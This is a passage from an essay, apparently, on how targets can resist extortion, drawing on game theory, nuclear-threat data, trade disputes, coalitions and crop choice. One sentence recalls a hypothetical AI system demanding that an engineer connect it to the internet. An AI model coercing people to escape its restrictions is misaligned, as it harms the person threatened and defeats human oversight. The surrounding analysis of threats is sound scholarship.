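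To separate these motives, Simunovic and colleagues ran a second version in which only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear. According to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up study, almost half of the players pressed the button when both buttons worked, but only one of 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. In a further test, the researchers sorted players into groups. Players attacked members of the other group 32% of the time and their own group 29% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

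The follow-up repeated the two-button game with 176 Japanese students, using lower stakes and instructions that avoided words like "attack". Each student started with 1,000 yen (about $9 at the time), and a strike cost the victim 500 yen. This time 19.3% pressed the button to strike, and the rate was the same against both groups. *Preemptive strikes*, another study using this game, varied the risk of attack and found that a higher risk led to more first strikes. In one of its experiments, part of the effect came from players feeling less hopeful.

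The experiment's result is uncomfortable for a potential target, because defenceless players were attacked in only one of 26 cases, and giving them a button made an attack far more likely. But the attacker had no reason to want anything from the victim. An extortionist does, and may leave a defenceless target alone only after the target has paid. The experiment also used the most dangerous design possible, in which a first strike completely disarms the other side and the players can't talk. It is strong evidence against counterthreats that an attacker can destroy, but much weaker evidence about ones that would survive an attack.

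### What nuclear weapons can and cannot obtain

Baumann used the Cold War to illustrate how retaliation lowers r1. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether nuclear weapons help a state make successful demands. They studied compellent threats, which are demands that another state change something, backed by a threat of force. A deterrent threat, by contrast, is meant to keep the other state from acting.

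The data cover 210 such threats between 1918 and 2001. Some came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of threatener and target, and in 49 of these the threatener had nuclear weapons. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener didn't have to use force. *Standoffs*, a chapter in Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, gives the results:

| | Nuclear threatener | Non-nuclear threatener |
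|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated success rate, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Threateners that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The estimates take account of conventional military strength, the importance of the issue and past conflicts between the two states. Given the number of cases, the 12-point gap in the second row is too small to show that nuclear weapons make threats less successful, but there is no sign that they make them more successful either.

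*Standoffs* explains resistance to nuclear threats partly by the harm that using nuclear weapons would do to the threatener. A state that dropped a nuclear bomb to win a dispute could expect sanctions and isolation, and other states might ally against it. Few demands are worth those consequences. North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and Iran held American embassy staff from 1979, and neither gave in to American threats, although neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In Baumann's terms, r1 can be low even when the target can't retaliate, because others may punish the threatener.

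A state whose survival is at stake might well use a ruinous weapon, so *Standoffs* accepts that nuclear threats can be credible in self-defence. This supports holding counterthreats for defence, but only indirectly, because the data measure how useful nuclear weapons are to the state making the demand. A list of threats also omits any case in which a target's nuclear weapons deterred someone from making a demand at all.

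Only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that targets usually care about most, compared with 72% for other states. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that nuclear states make demands that targets are less willing to accept. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed gave much the same result.

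Researchers disagree about whether states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents do better in crises. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva defends the finding that they do, using an older, widely used dataset. *Standoffs* objects that about 85% of the crises in that dataset contain no coercive threat, and that the dataset counts military victories as successes. One such victory was the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States and its allies won after Iraq had rejected their demand to leave Kuwait.

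Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps in the debate over these threats have neglected how states choose which crises to enter. When states know each other's weapons and can stay out of a crisis, those that enter one anyway tend to be well matched, and the outcome depends on what they signal during it. Weapons should matter more when a threat takes the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to stay out.

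Their argument also applies to someone like Bob. If he shows everyone his button, the people it would deter will leave him alone. Anyone who threatens him anyway has probably already taken the button into account and may have little to lose, so he shouldn't expect to stop her by reminding her of it.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are metals used in products such as strong magnets. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China can therefore do great harm by withholding exports, and it has used this power in its trade dispute with the United States.

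The dispute began before the 2025 tariffs. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that many saw this as retaliation for American limits on chip exports. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on countries around the world, China put export controls on seven rare earths. In October it widened them and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, as described in The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

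Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. The two governments paused their latest tariffs, and China put off the rare-earth controls and promised to buy American soybeans again.

This sequence fits the idea that the controls gave Washington a reason to settle, but doesn't prove it, because tariffs and farm purchases were part of the same bargain. Although the earlier mineral ban had also shown what China could do, it hadn't prevented the tariffs. If the controls worked, it was because China imposed economic costs and then offered to lift them.

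As a counterthreat, the controls are public, discretionary and adjustable. China can grant or refuse licences, add materials to the list or suspend the rules for a fixed time. Suspending them keeps the counterthreat available while avoiding the drawbacks of using it. The counterthreat depends on American buyers having few other suppliers, but using it gives them a reason to find more. American officials have urged other large economies to rely less on Chinese minerals.

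By late November 2026 the truce still held, but with shorter time limits. China had extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, the day the truce was due to expire, and its suspension of the December 2024 ban to 27 January. Other licensing rules and a prohibition on exports to American military users remained in force. Washington complained that China wasn't fully keeping its promises on minerals and farm purchases. *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), an article carried by the news aggregator Head Topics, reported that rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the 2025 escalation.

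Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Six days later, the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including 20% on Chinese goods. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the rate for China could rise to 40% if talks go badly, and that the proposals largely replace tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. Hearings were to start on 25 January. China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). The ministry also welcomed an American exemption for goods covered by a $30 billion tariff-cutting arrangement the two countries reached in September.

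The counterthreat has not ended the dispute or stopped Washington from proposing further tariffs. The two governments disagree about the default, so each can describe its own measures as a reply to the other's. An outside observer can't easily tell which is deterring and which is extorting, and the governments may disagree about this even in private.

### Signs of provocation and ways to look defensive

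A target should keep checking how others react to her counterthreat. These are signs that it is provoking them:

- They arm or shield themselves soon after learning of it, and give it as the reason.
- They try to disable it, or start preparing to act at very short notice.
- Each reply leads to another one, and truces get shorter.
- People who had shown no hostility begin to keep their distance.

Larger demands are harder to interpret. Bob's button made small demands unprofitable for Alice, so fewer but larger demands may mean the button is working. More frequent demands are a worse sign, and harm without any demand is worse still, because it may mean someone is striking first out of fear.

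The best way to look defensive is to choose a counterthreat that would be useless for extortion. Bob's button destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. To use it for extortion under Baumann's conditions, he would have to demand more than the $1,000 he would lose but less than half of the $2,000 she would lose, which is impossible because both limits are $1,000. The stronger button, which destroys $5,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, would let him demand anything between $1,000 and $2,500, so Alice would have good reason to fear it.

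Bob can deter Alice without gaining the means to extort her if pressing his button costs him more. If it destroys $6,000 of Alice's money and $3,000 of his own, neither of them has a demand that meets the conditions. But he would be more reluctant to press it, so he would need a firmer commitment.

Bob can solve both problems by giving the button to a third party, such as a lawyer, with instructions to press it if, and only if, Alice has pressed hers. Alice then knows that he can't use it to make demands of his own and can't lose his nerve. He should choose someone she can't bribe, and let her read the instructions.

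Bob can also tell Alice what will and won't trigger the button, and offer to accept the same arrangement from her. If he has to retaliate in smaller ways, he can choose reversible measures and say what would end them. The mildest counterthreat is to stop trading with anyone who threatens him, which takes nothing Alice already owns.

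## Forming a coalition against threateners

The members of a coalition against threateners each promise to punish anyone who threatens one of them. If Alice threatens Bob and only he stops trading with her, she can sell to someone else, but if every merchant in town stops, she has no business left. The simplest version in *Factors of extortion scenarios* is a pair of potential targets who pledge to support each other.

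The pledge works like a counterthreat that several people hold together, so it raises the threatener's cost and lowers r1.

### Ten people with $1,000 each

Baumann asks what would change if Alice could destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. He calls this "splitting up". Suppose she has a separate button for each person, each button costs her $50 to press, and she demands $100 from each person.

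If the ten don't coordinate, the ratios are the same as in Bob's case, but their position is worse. Once Bob had refused, Alice had no reason to spend $500 on ruining him. Now she can spend only $50 to ruin the first person who refuses, and this pays off if it frightens just one of the others into paying. Baumann thinks splitting up is probably harmful in this case, because Alice can threaten people separately with impunity. He suggests ransomware might be an example.

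Now suppose the ten form a coalition. Each member has a small button that costs $20 to press and destroys $100 of Alice's money. If she ruins one member, the other nine press theirs, and she loses $950 in all.

| | Bob alone | Each of ten, uncoordinated | Each of ten, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Carrying out the threat costs her | $500 | $50 | $950 |
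| Gain ratio (r1) | 2 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Chance of payment she needs | 33% | 33% | 90% |
| Harm ratio (t) | 20 | 20 | 1.05 |
| Refusal ratio (r2) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A larger demand doesn't help her, because she would have to ask for more than $950 to bring r1 above 1, and r2 also rises above 1 once she asks for more than $500. Baumann points out that she can take less from each member than she could from Bob, but has just as much to lose if the others retaliate. The coalition can leave her with no workable demand by doing only $450 of damage, whereas Bob needed a button that destroyed $5,000 of her money.

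Alice could threaten all ten at once, but Baumann thinks this would be difficult. If she will settle for nine payments, each member hopes to be the one who doesn't pay. If she insists on ten, anyone who pays may lose the rest of his money because someone else refused. Even if each member were 90% likely to pay, the chance that all ten would pay is only 35%.

Baumann isn't confident that splitting up works, and he thinks joining up may be more promising. Bob can't split himself up, but groups of people with similar values can choose between the two strategies, and perhaps advanced AI systems can too.

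People who share values can also protect what they all care about. If Alice threatens it, she gives all of them a reason to retaliate. Winning others over to your values therefore brings you allies, but it also makes threateners more likely to target those values. A general dislike of extortion can protect even someone whose concerns nobody else shares.

### Why members might not do their part

Once Alice has ruined one member, Carol, the other nine would each lose $20 by punishing Alice and recover nothing. If one of them stays out, Alice still loses $850, so each could think that his button hardly matters. If all nine stay out for this reason, Alice loses only the $50 she spent ruining Carol.

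Baumann describes measures against extortion as a public goods game. Everyone benefits from a contribution, including people who make none, so each person is tempted to free-ride. Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each pledge costs the member who makes it $20 and reduces every member's expected losses by $5. If all ten pledge, each spends $20 and avoids $50 in expected losses. But a member who withdraws his own pledge saves $20 and adds only $5 to his expected losses. The same temptation leads people to spend too little on backups that would also protect others.

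Some people have more at stake than others, and a member whose own pledge saved her $25 would pledge even if nobody else did. Baumann expects the agents most vulnerable to extortion to contribute most.

A coalition can also refuse to protect members who didn't help last time. Anyone who values future protection at more than $20 then has reason to pay $20 to press the button. A general campaign against extortion can't use this sanction, because free riders can't be excluded from the benefits of having fewer extortionists.

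Baumann thinks an agent may have reason to contribute even if she might make threats herself. Suppose Alice's targets pay two times in three, and she always carries out her threat when they refuse. She gains $500 per threat on average, while her target loses $4,000. Someone equally likely to be on either side would lose $1,750 on average, so she would be better off if such threats were impossible. Only someone more than 89% sure of being the threatener would want them to remain possible.

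### Criminal law

Criminal law is the widest coalition of this kind. Taxpayers must fund it whether or not they expect to need protection, and police and judges punish threateners because it is their job. Baumann suggests that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, examines why society needs laws against threats. He uses "extortion" for threats of future injury to a person or property, "robbery" for threats of immediate harm, and "blackmail" for threats to expose information. He argues that punishing blackmail benefits society because people can then act without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts secret. The law allows some threats, and one of Shavell's examples is a customer who threatens to take her business elsewhere unless the price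 comes down.

Enforcement can help people who took no part in it. Calamunci and Drago found that in the four years after the authorities placed a firm run by organised crime under judicial administration, other firms' performance rose by 2.2% and their turnover by 0.7%. Some of that gain may have come from losing a criminal competitor rather than from less extortion.

The law can also punish targets for giving in, as a national ban on ransom payments does. But the law can't do much if victims are too frightened to report threats, or if the threatener is abroad or is a government. Targets in these situations may have to build their own coalition.

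### Designing the pledge

Founders have to choose whom to admit, and a useful member is both able and willing to hurt the threatener. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes research by Ashley Leeds, Jesse Johnson and Ahra Wu, who found that both qualities matter in military alliances. Several weak pledges may not substitute for a strong one. According to Huang, a mix of shallow or conditional pledges before the Second World War showed Germany that no ally was both willing and able to intervene.

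Members also have to define what triggers help. If the pledge is vague, they can abandon a victim by claiming that it doesn't cover her case, or a member can drag the others into a quarrel she started. Leppo argues that states use precise activation conditions to reduce both risks. A narrow promise can also be easier to believe. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) argues that democracies may prefer limited or flexible commitments that they expect to keep.

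The members must also decide how to share the loss if Alice presses. Punishing her costs the other nine members $20 each, but Carol loses $1,000. If Carol bears that loss alone, she should still pay Alice's $100 whenever she thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press. If the others promise to cover half the loss, about $56 each, r2 rises from 0.11 to 0.25 and Carol should pay only if the chance is above 20%. If they promise to cover all of it, about $111 each, she has no reason to pay. As with any insurance, full cover may make members careless or tempt them to stage an attack.

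Finally, the coalition needs a way to verify members' claims that they have been threatened. Members can keep every message from a threatener and agree in advance who will examine the evidence. A slow examination gives the threatener time to do more damage. But if the coalition acts on a member's word alone, she could use a false claim to turn it against an innocent person.

### How members can misuse the power to punish

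A coalition against threateners can give its members the means to commit extortion. Suppose Alice has threatened nobody, but Carol demands $400 from her and says she will otherwise report her to the coalition for making threats. If the others would believe the report, it would cost Alice $900 and Carol nothing.

*The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) analyses this problem with a model called the extortion game. A principal deals once with each of a long series of agents. The agent chooses an effort e, which is worth e to the principal and costs him c(e). The principal then chooses a payment s, so she gains e − s and he gains s − c(e). Nobody else sees what happened, but the agent can send a message that all later agents will see.

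Cooperation is possible in a version where the agent decides what message to send only after the principal has paid him or refused. If he has worked and she doesn't pay him, he sends a bad report, and later agents stop working for her. If he hasn't worked, he sends the same message whether or not she pays, so she has no reason to pay him.

In the extortion game, the agent tells the person paying him, before she pays, which message he will send for each possible payment, and he has to keep his word. Suppose he would normally work and receive s. She is willing to pay that much because a bad report would make her lose cooperation worth at least s. She would lose just as much from the report if he had done no work, so he can do nothing, demand slightly less than s, and threaten a bad report if she refuses. She pays, and he gets almost s without working.

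Because every agent has the same temptation, none of them works. The principal then has no future cooperation to lose, so a bad report can't hurt her and she pays nothing. Barron and Guo prove that effort and pay are zero in every period of every equilibrium.

They express the agent's power over the principal as his leverage:

L = δ/(1 − δ) × (V_high − V_low)

V_high and V_low are her average future gains per period after the best and worst messages he could send, and δ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. In the basic model, L is the same whether or not he works. He will work only if doing so gives him more leverage.

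Barron and Guo illustrate the problem with a network of Airbnb hosts that a journalist exposed in 2019. The hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute. Guests could ask Airbnb for a refund, but the hosts wrote scathing reviews of those who complained, and a bad review makes it harder to rent from other hosts. The scandal prompted action from the FBI. Sellers in the early days of eBay similarly threatened to give bad reviews to buyers who complained.

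### Which remedies work

One remedy is to investigate the agents' effort. Suppose an Airbnb host chooses an effort e from 0 to 1, which is worth $100 × e to the guest and costs the host $50 × e². An investigator then announces whether the host did his job, and the chance of a favourable finding is e. Under the best rule, the host's review counts only if the finding is favourable.

If a review that counts can do L dollars of damage, the host can demand e × L on average. After subtracting his costs, he does best by choosing e = L/100. The guest keeps 100e − eL, which equals 100e − 100e² and is highest when e is one half. The results are as follows:

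| | Effort | Guest pays | Guest gains | Host gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts can't extort | 1 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Hosts can extort, no investigation | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hosts can extort, effort investigated | 0.5 | $25 | $25 | $12.50 |

The investigation restores half the host's effort, provided the guest weighs the next stay at least two thirds as heavily as this one. The host earns more than his costs because he could otherwise make less effort and still hope for a lucky finding. Barron and Guo note that the guest has a motive to fabricate evidence against him, so the investigators must also guard against that.

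Investigating payments usually doesn't help, because it can show whether the guest paid but not whether the host deserved the payment. It helps only when the payment and the chance of each finding are related in a special way, and the guest must still sometimes be punished when both sides have behaved as expected.

Lasting relationships between two parties are another remedy. Suppose the principal and each agent will keep dealing with each other, good relations are worth $10 more to each of them than bad ones, and a bad report costs her $10. An agent who has worked can then demand up to $20, because refusing him would bring her both a bad report and bad relations. If he hasn't worked, they can agree to stay on good terms only if she refuses to pay him. The $10 she gains by refusing offsets the harm of his report, so he can extort nothing. He also faces $10 of bad relations for not working.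 Working is therefore worth $30 more to him, three times the value of good relations, so he is willing to make an effort that costs up to $30. A harsher collective punishment wouldn't raise this limit.

Threats keep working where relationships are weak. At the General Motors plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, workers threatened to file grievances so they could get away with absenteeism and taking drugs at work. Productivity was low and the plant eventually closed.

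In a version of Barron and Guo's model where believable threats are harder for some agents to make than for others, honest work and extortion coexist. The best punishments there are typically milder than they would be if nobody could extort. Extortionists may seek out groups that punish collectively without checking claims, and groups with restricted, stable membership are less exposed to this.

A coalition against extortion needs to check whether Alice really made a threat. Proof that she refused to pay Carol wouldn't be enough, because she may have owed Carol nothing. A coalition can also prefer members who have valuable dealings with the people they might accuse.

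### Refusing the Mafia in Palermo

Many firms in Palermo pay the Mafia a protection charge called the *pizzo*. Since 2004 the association Addiopizzo has invited firms to resist and join a public list, and encouraged consumers to buy from listed firms. By the time of Gunnarson's *Changing the Game*, it had mobilised about 800 firms and 10,000 citizens.

Customers mainly help by rewarding businesses that refuse to pay, which makes paying relatively less attractive. The courts punish the extortionists. Addiopizzo supports victims and joins trials as a civil party. In one case about extortion in the Noce neighbourhood, it joined alongside a building contractor and his worker.

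Gunnarson treats Palermo as a hard test of collective action because organised crime is so strong there. Her statistical analysis compares firms that joined at different times, so it can't show how they differ from firms that never joined. Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Resisting the Extortion Racket*, compared members with non-members. Firms with more employees and better-educated staff were more likely to join, while older firms and those with more assets were less likely. Joining was more common in better-educated, more developed districts.

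The result for assets doesn't fit the expectation that those with the most to lose contribute the most. This may be because joining the list exposes a firm to reprisals, and a firm with more property has more for the Mafia to destroy. If so, a coalition may need to compensate the richest firms to get them to join. These studies explain who joins but don't measure whether joining reduces the demands a firm receives.

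### Do defence pacts deter attacks?

States that sign a defence pact promise to help each other if attacked. In a 2011 study of pacts from 1816 to 2001, Johnson and Leeds found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others.

In *Do Alliances Really Deter* (2015), Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers tested this differently. They looked at ten-year periods in which a state might form an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often conflicts occurred before and after that point. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) summarises their conclusion as evidence that alliances don't prevent war.

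Both kinds of comparison are hard to interpret because states often look for allies when they already expect trouble, so conflict may rise after they sign a pact even if the pact prevented something worse. In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied that their finding holds under many of the changes their critics made. They traced the disagreement to one choice in the critics' research design, which they considered suitable for testing the "steps-to-war" argument but not for testing deterrence. That argument treats alliances as one of several moves by which rivals alarm each other and drift towards war. Leeds and Johnson accept that parts of it could be true even if pacts also deter.

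*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* offers a way to reconcile the two views. Its formal model suggests that both analyses include cases that can't distinguish provocation from deterrence. Its reanalysis of both datasets suggests that pacts provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. If this is right, a coalition against a known threatener is safer than one that alarms someone who had posed no danger.

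### The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate when another country applies or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy change on the EU or one of its members. The Independent's *What are EU anti-coercion instruments?* lists possible countermeasures, including limits on trade and investment, weaker protection for intellectual property and exclusion from public contracts worth about €2 trillion a year.

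The procedure has the safeguards a coalition needs against false claims, but they make it slow. The European Commission has up to four months to examine a case. Member governments then have eight to ten weeks to confirm that coercion occurred, which requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. The Commission next tries to negotiate, and retaliation requires another vote. The process can take up to a year.

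TV BUS's *¿Cuál es el instrumento anticoerción, la “bazuca” de la UE* reports that officials discussed using the EU's anti-coercion instrument in spring 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, but the member states took no action. Some members of the European Parliament and analysts had warned that a measure nobody uses is a weak deterrent.

In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with tariffs of 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June until they reached a deal for the sale of Greenland, a Danish territory. EU governments prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. France and the European Parliament also called for the EU to use the instrument, but Brussels held back while it tried to negotiate. Trump later softened his threats. denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian summary of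 a Politico report from November 2026, describes these events. By then the EU had still never used the instrument.

The possibility of retaliation may have contributed to Trump's change of tone, but so may the talks. The six directly threatened countries were far from being able to act, because they needed at least nine others to agree even that coercion was taking place.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, covers 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries most affected never made up the required majority. The broadest episode involved seven countries, and 12 of the EU's 27 members don't appear in any. Governments that weren't targets had to consider the risk of retaliation against themselves before the EU had decided whether any member was under pressure.

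GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over the response. It also recommends sharing targeted countries' costs, and the Commission plans to present a solidarity mechanism in December 2026. At present, 13 governments can prevent a finding of coercion by not supporting it. France and Germany have proposed a new, faster tool that would reverse this voting rule. According to denar.mk, the Commission could then act unless a qualified majority blocked it.

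Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion, and that the main question is whether its members can agree to use it. In 2021, the European Council on Foreign Relations had already warned in *Measured response* that the tool could bring more risks than benefits if its countermeasures weren't effective and credible.

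### How a coalition can widen a conflict

Coalitions can draw more people into a fight. If Alice ruins Carol and nobody responds, the two of them lose $1,050 between them. If the other nine members punish Alice, the total loss rises to $2,130. If Alice has nine friends with the same small buttons and each of them hits one of the punishers, the total loss rises to $3,210, and 18 people who had no part in the original demand are now fighting. Political scientists use the term "chain-ganging" for alliances pulling states into wars this way.

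Protection can also embolden the people who have it. If Carol knows that nine others will defend her whatever she does, she may stop paying her debts to Alice and call any complaint a threat. Benson (2013) expects states to start more conflicts if they want to change the existing order and their allies have promised unconditional support. Some allies make such promises because they think a partner needs freedom to provoke an opponent in order to deter it. A coalition that only wants to prevent extortion can refuse to help members who started the quarrel.

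Johnson and Wolford (2022) argue in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* that there is often no good reason to fear that an alliance will push a dispute closer to war if it fails to deter the challenge. Signs that allies are unreliable invite challenges, but they also encourage the challenged state to make concessions instead of fighting. This is limited comfort to a target of extortion, since she may avoid the fight only by giving in.

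Outsiders may see a defensive coalition as a bloc preparing to make demands, and form one of their own. For example, in November 2026 China threatened to retaliate over a trade tool that the EU was still planning, as reported in Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). France and Germany had called their proposal a "second strike" instrument, and Brussels has been looking for a name that sounds less like nuclear war and makes clear that the tool is for responding to others.

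A coalition's name won't reassure anyone if its powers suggest a different purpose. Members can give the same assurances as someone who holds a counterthreat alone. In 1990, for example, limits on NATO troops helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept a reunified Germany's membership of the alliance. Members can also invite the people they fear to join. If Alice joins on the same terms as everyone else, she gains protection from threats and has less reason to form her own bloc.

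## Choosing what to hold and what to back up

Counterthreats and coalitions make harming Bob worse for whoever does it. Bob can also reduce what anyone would gain by threatening him. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* proposes holding knowledge instead of money for this purpose.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD and no money, and that Alice has a button that would annul the degree and erase his memory of it. She could ruin him, but she has nothing to demand because he has nothing she wants. Baumann admits that having nothing an extortionist wants may not be a very practical strategy.

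### What she threatens and what she demands

Most people own something that others want. Suppose Bob keeps $300 in cash and has put the other $9,700 into knowledge. Alice's button would destroy both, and pressing it still costs her $500.

| | All in cash | $300 in cash, the rest in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands | $1,000 | $300 |
| Gain ratio (r1) | 2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of payment she needs | 33% | 63% |
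| Refusal ratio (r2) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Bob should pay if the chance of her pressing is above | 10% | 3% |

Alice can't get more than $300, so r1 falls below 1 and she needs to be much surer that Bob will pay. But r2 has fallen too. Bob would now be paying $300 to protect $9,700, so he should pay even if he thinks she is almost certainly bluffing. If Alice realises this, she may well be 63% sure that he will pay. Bob's only reliable gain is a limit on his losses from paying, because Alice can't take cash he doesn't have.

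Alice has no use for his knowledge, but she can still threaten to destroy it. A target therefore has to ask, for everything they hold, whether a threatener could use it and whether a threatener could destroy it.

| | Could a threatener use it? | Could a threatener destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | Yes | Yes |
| Family photographs | No | Yes |
| A professional skill | Only through the owner's work | Only by injuring the owner |
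| A discovery the owner has published | Yes, without asking | No |

Personal photographs can expose their owner to extortion even though nobody would steal them, because someone could threaten to burn them unless the owner hands over cash.

Alice may also demand something other than money, such as labour. If Bob's knowledge lets him earn $100 a day, ten days' work is worth $1,000 to her and brings r1 back to 2. But labour is harder to collect than cash. She has to supervise him, she may not be able to tell good work from bad, and he has ten days to escape or call the police. If all this costs her $600, her gain is $400 and r1 is 0.8.

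Other demands need no supervision. In Baumann's earlier example, the AI system demanded that an engineer connect it to the internet, which takes a moment and doesn't depend on his savings. Someone who can open a door, sign a permit or keep quiet about a crime can still be a target even if she has no money.

The amount a threatener would lose by carrying out the threat is a rough upper limit on how much wealth a target should leave where the threatener can use it. Alice loses $500 by pressing the button, so Bob brings r1 below 1 by keeping less than $500 within her reach. If he leaves $300 there, that would still tempt someone who loses only $50 by pressing, since r1 would then be 6.

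### Hostages and hold-up

People sometimes hand over something precious as security for a promise. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied how such hostages support trade, and noted that credible commitments and credible threats both tend to go with irreversible, specialised investments. In one of his illustrations, a king who loves his two daughters equally must give one as a hostage. He does better to offer the ugly princess, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

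The ideal hostage is therefore worth a great deal to the giver and little to the holder, much like Bob's knowledge or his photographs. This protects the king against someone who wants to keep the princess, but not against extortion. He loves her as much as her sister, so the holder can threaten to harm her unless he hands over a castle.

A machine built for one customer's needs is of little use to a thief, but that customer can threaten to stop using it unless the owner lowers the price. Economists call this hold-up. In a 1978 example by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, a publisher agrees to rent a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, so he just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500.

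Once the press is installed, the publisher can threaten to stop renting it unless the owner lowers the price. The owner would accept anything above $3,500 a day, so the publisher can take almost $2,000 a day from him. If there were no other customer and the press were worth only $1,000 a day elsewhere, he would accept anything above $2,500 a day and could lose almost $3,000 a day. He would not have installed the press for either price.

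If the publisher walks away, he leaves the owner worse off than if they had never met, which an ordinary customer would not, because the owner has already sunk his money into the press. The owner can protect himself with a long-term contract, or the publisher can own the press. The owner could also choose equipment with several possible customers, which would make him less dependent on any one of them, but such equipment is also easier for a thief to sell. Skills avoid this trade-off better than machines do, because a skilled worker can serve many customers and nobody can use her skill without her.

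### Crops that are hard to take

Farmers have faced the same choice for thousands of years. Cereals ripen all at once, so farmers must store them to eat year-round. A granary is easy to find, and its contents are compact and keep well. Cassava and many other roots can stay in the ground until the family needs them, but they are about 70% water and rot soon after harvest. A tax collector or bandit can cart off a year's wheat in a day, but he would have to dig up cassava himself and eat it quickly.

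Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that this difference explains where states arose. They think rulers appeared where food was easy to take, and that their taking it created a food surplus. The usual theory is that the surplus came first, because farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that it then fed a ruling class.

In one model, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can tax or loot, and cereals, which tax collectors and bandits can take. Cereals are worth growing only if they yield enough extra to cover what the farmer expects to lose. For example, if tax collectors or bandits take a fifth of the grain, the cereal has to yield over 25% more food than the tuber. In the model, a state can exist only where taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. Farmers are better off under a state than among bandits, partly because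 rulers can commit to taking a smaller share.

Mayshar and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies. Because a society's rulers might influence what its farmers grow, the researchers used the land's natural suitability for cereals over tubers to isolate the effect of the crop. Societies that grew cereals had more complex hierarchies and, where data exist, heavier taxes. Those that lived on roots and tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies with no farming. More productive land had no such effect.

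The dataset leans towards isolated societies of the 18th and 19th centuries, and some unmeasured feature of the land could explain the pattern. To reduce that risk, the researchers also looked at what happened when crops crossed the Atlantic after Columbus. Countries where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over tubers developed more hierarchy, while countries where they only made the land more productive did not. This is better evidence because it compares the same places before and after a change in what they could grow.

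This doesn't show that anyone planted cassava to avoid taxes. The political scientist James C. Scott made that further claim about the hill peoples of Southeast Asia in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). He called roots such as cassava "escape crops" because people could scatter their plots, leave the roots in the ground and move away when soldiers came. If he is right, these farmers did what Baumann advises. But the choice of crop alone doesn't reveal their motive, because steep, remote land suits some crops better than others and is hard for an army to reach whatever grows there.

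### Education after expulsion

A more recent case offers better evidence about motives. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took Poland's eastern territories, known as Kresy, and Poland gained German land to the west. Over two million Poles had to leave their homes and land in Kresy, and most resettled in the formerly German areas.

Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Forced Migration and Human Capital*, compared the descendants of these families with other Poles, using a survey of almost 30,000 people. Those with ancestors from Kresy had on average one more year of schooling, and about 62% had finished secondary school, against 48% of the rest. Before the war, Poles in Kresy had been less literate than those in central Poland, with a literacy rate of 58% against 64%.

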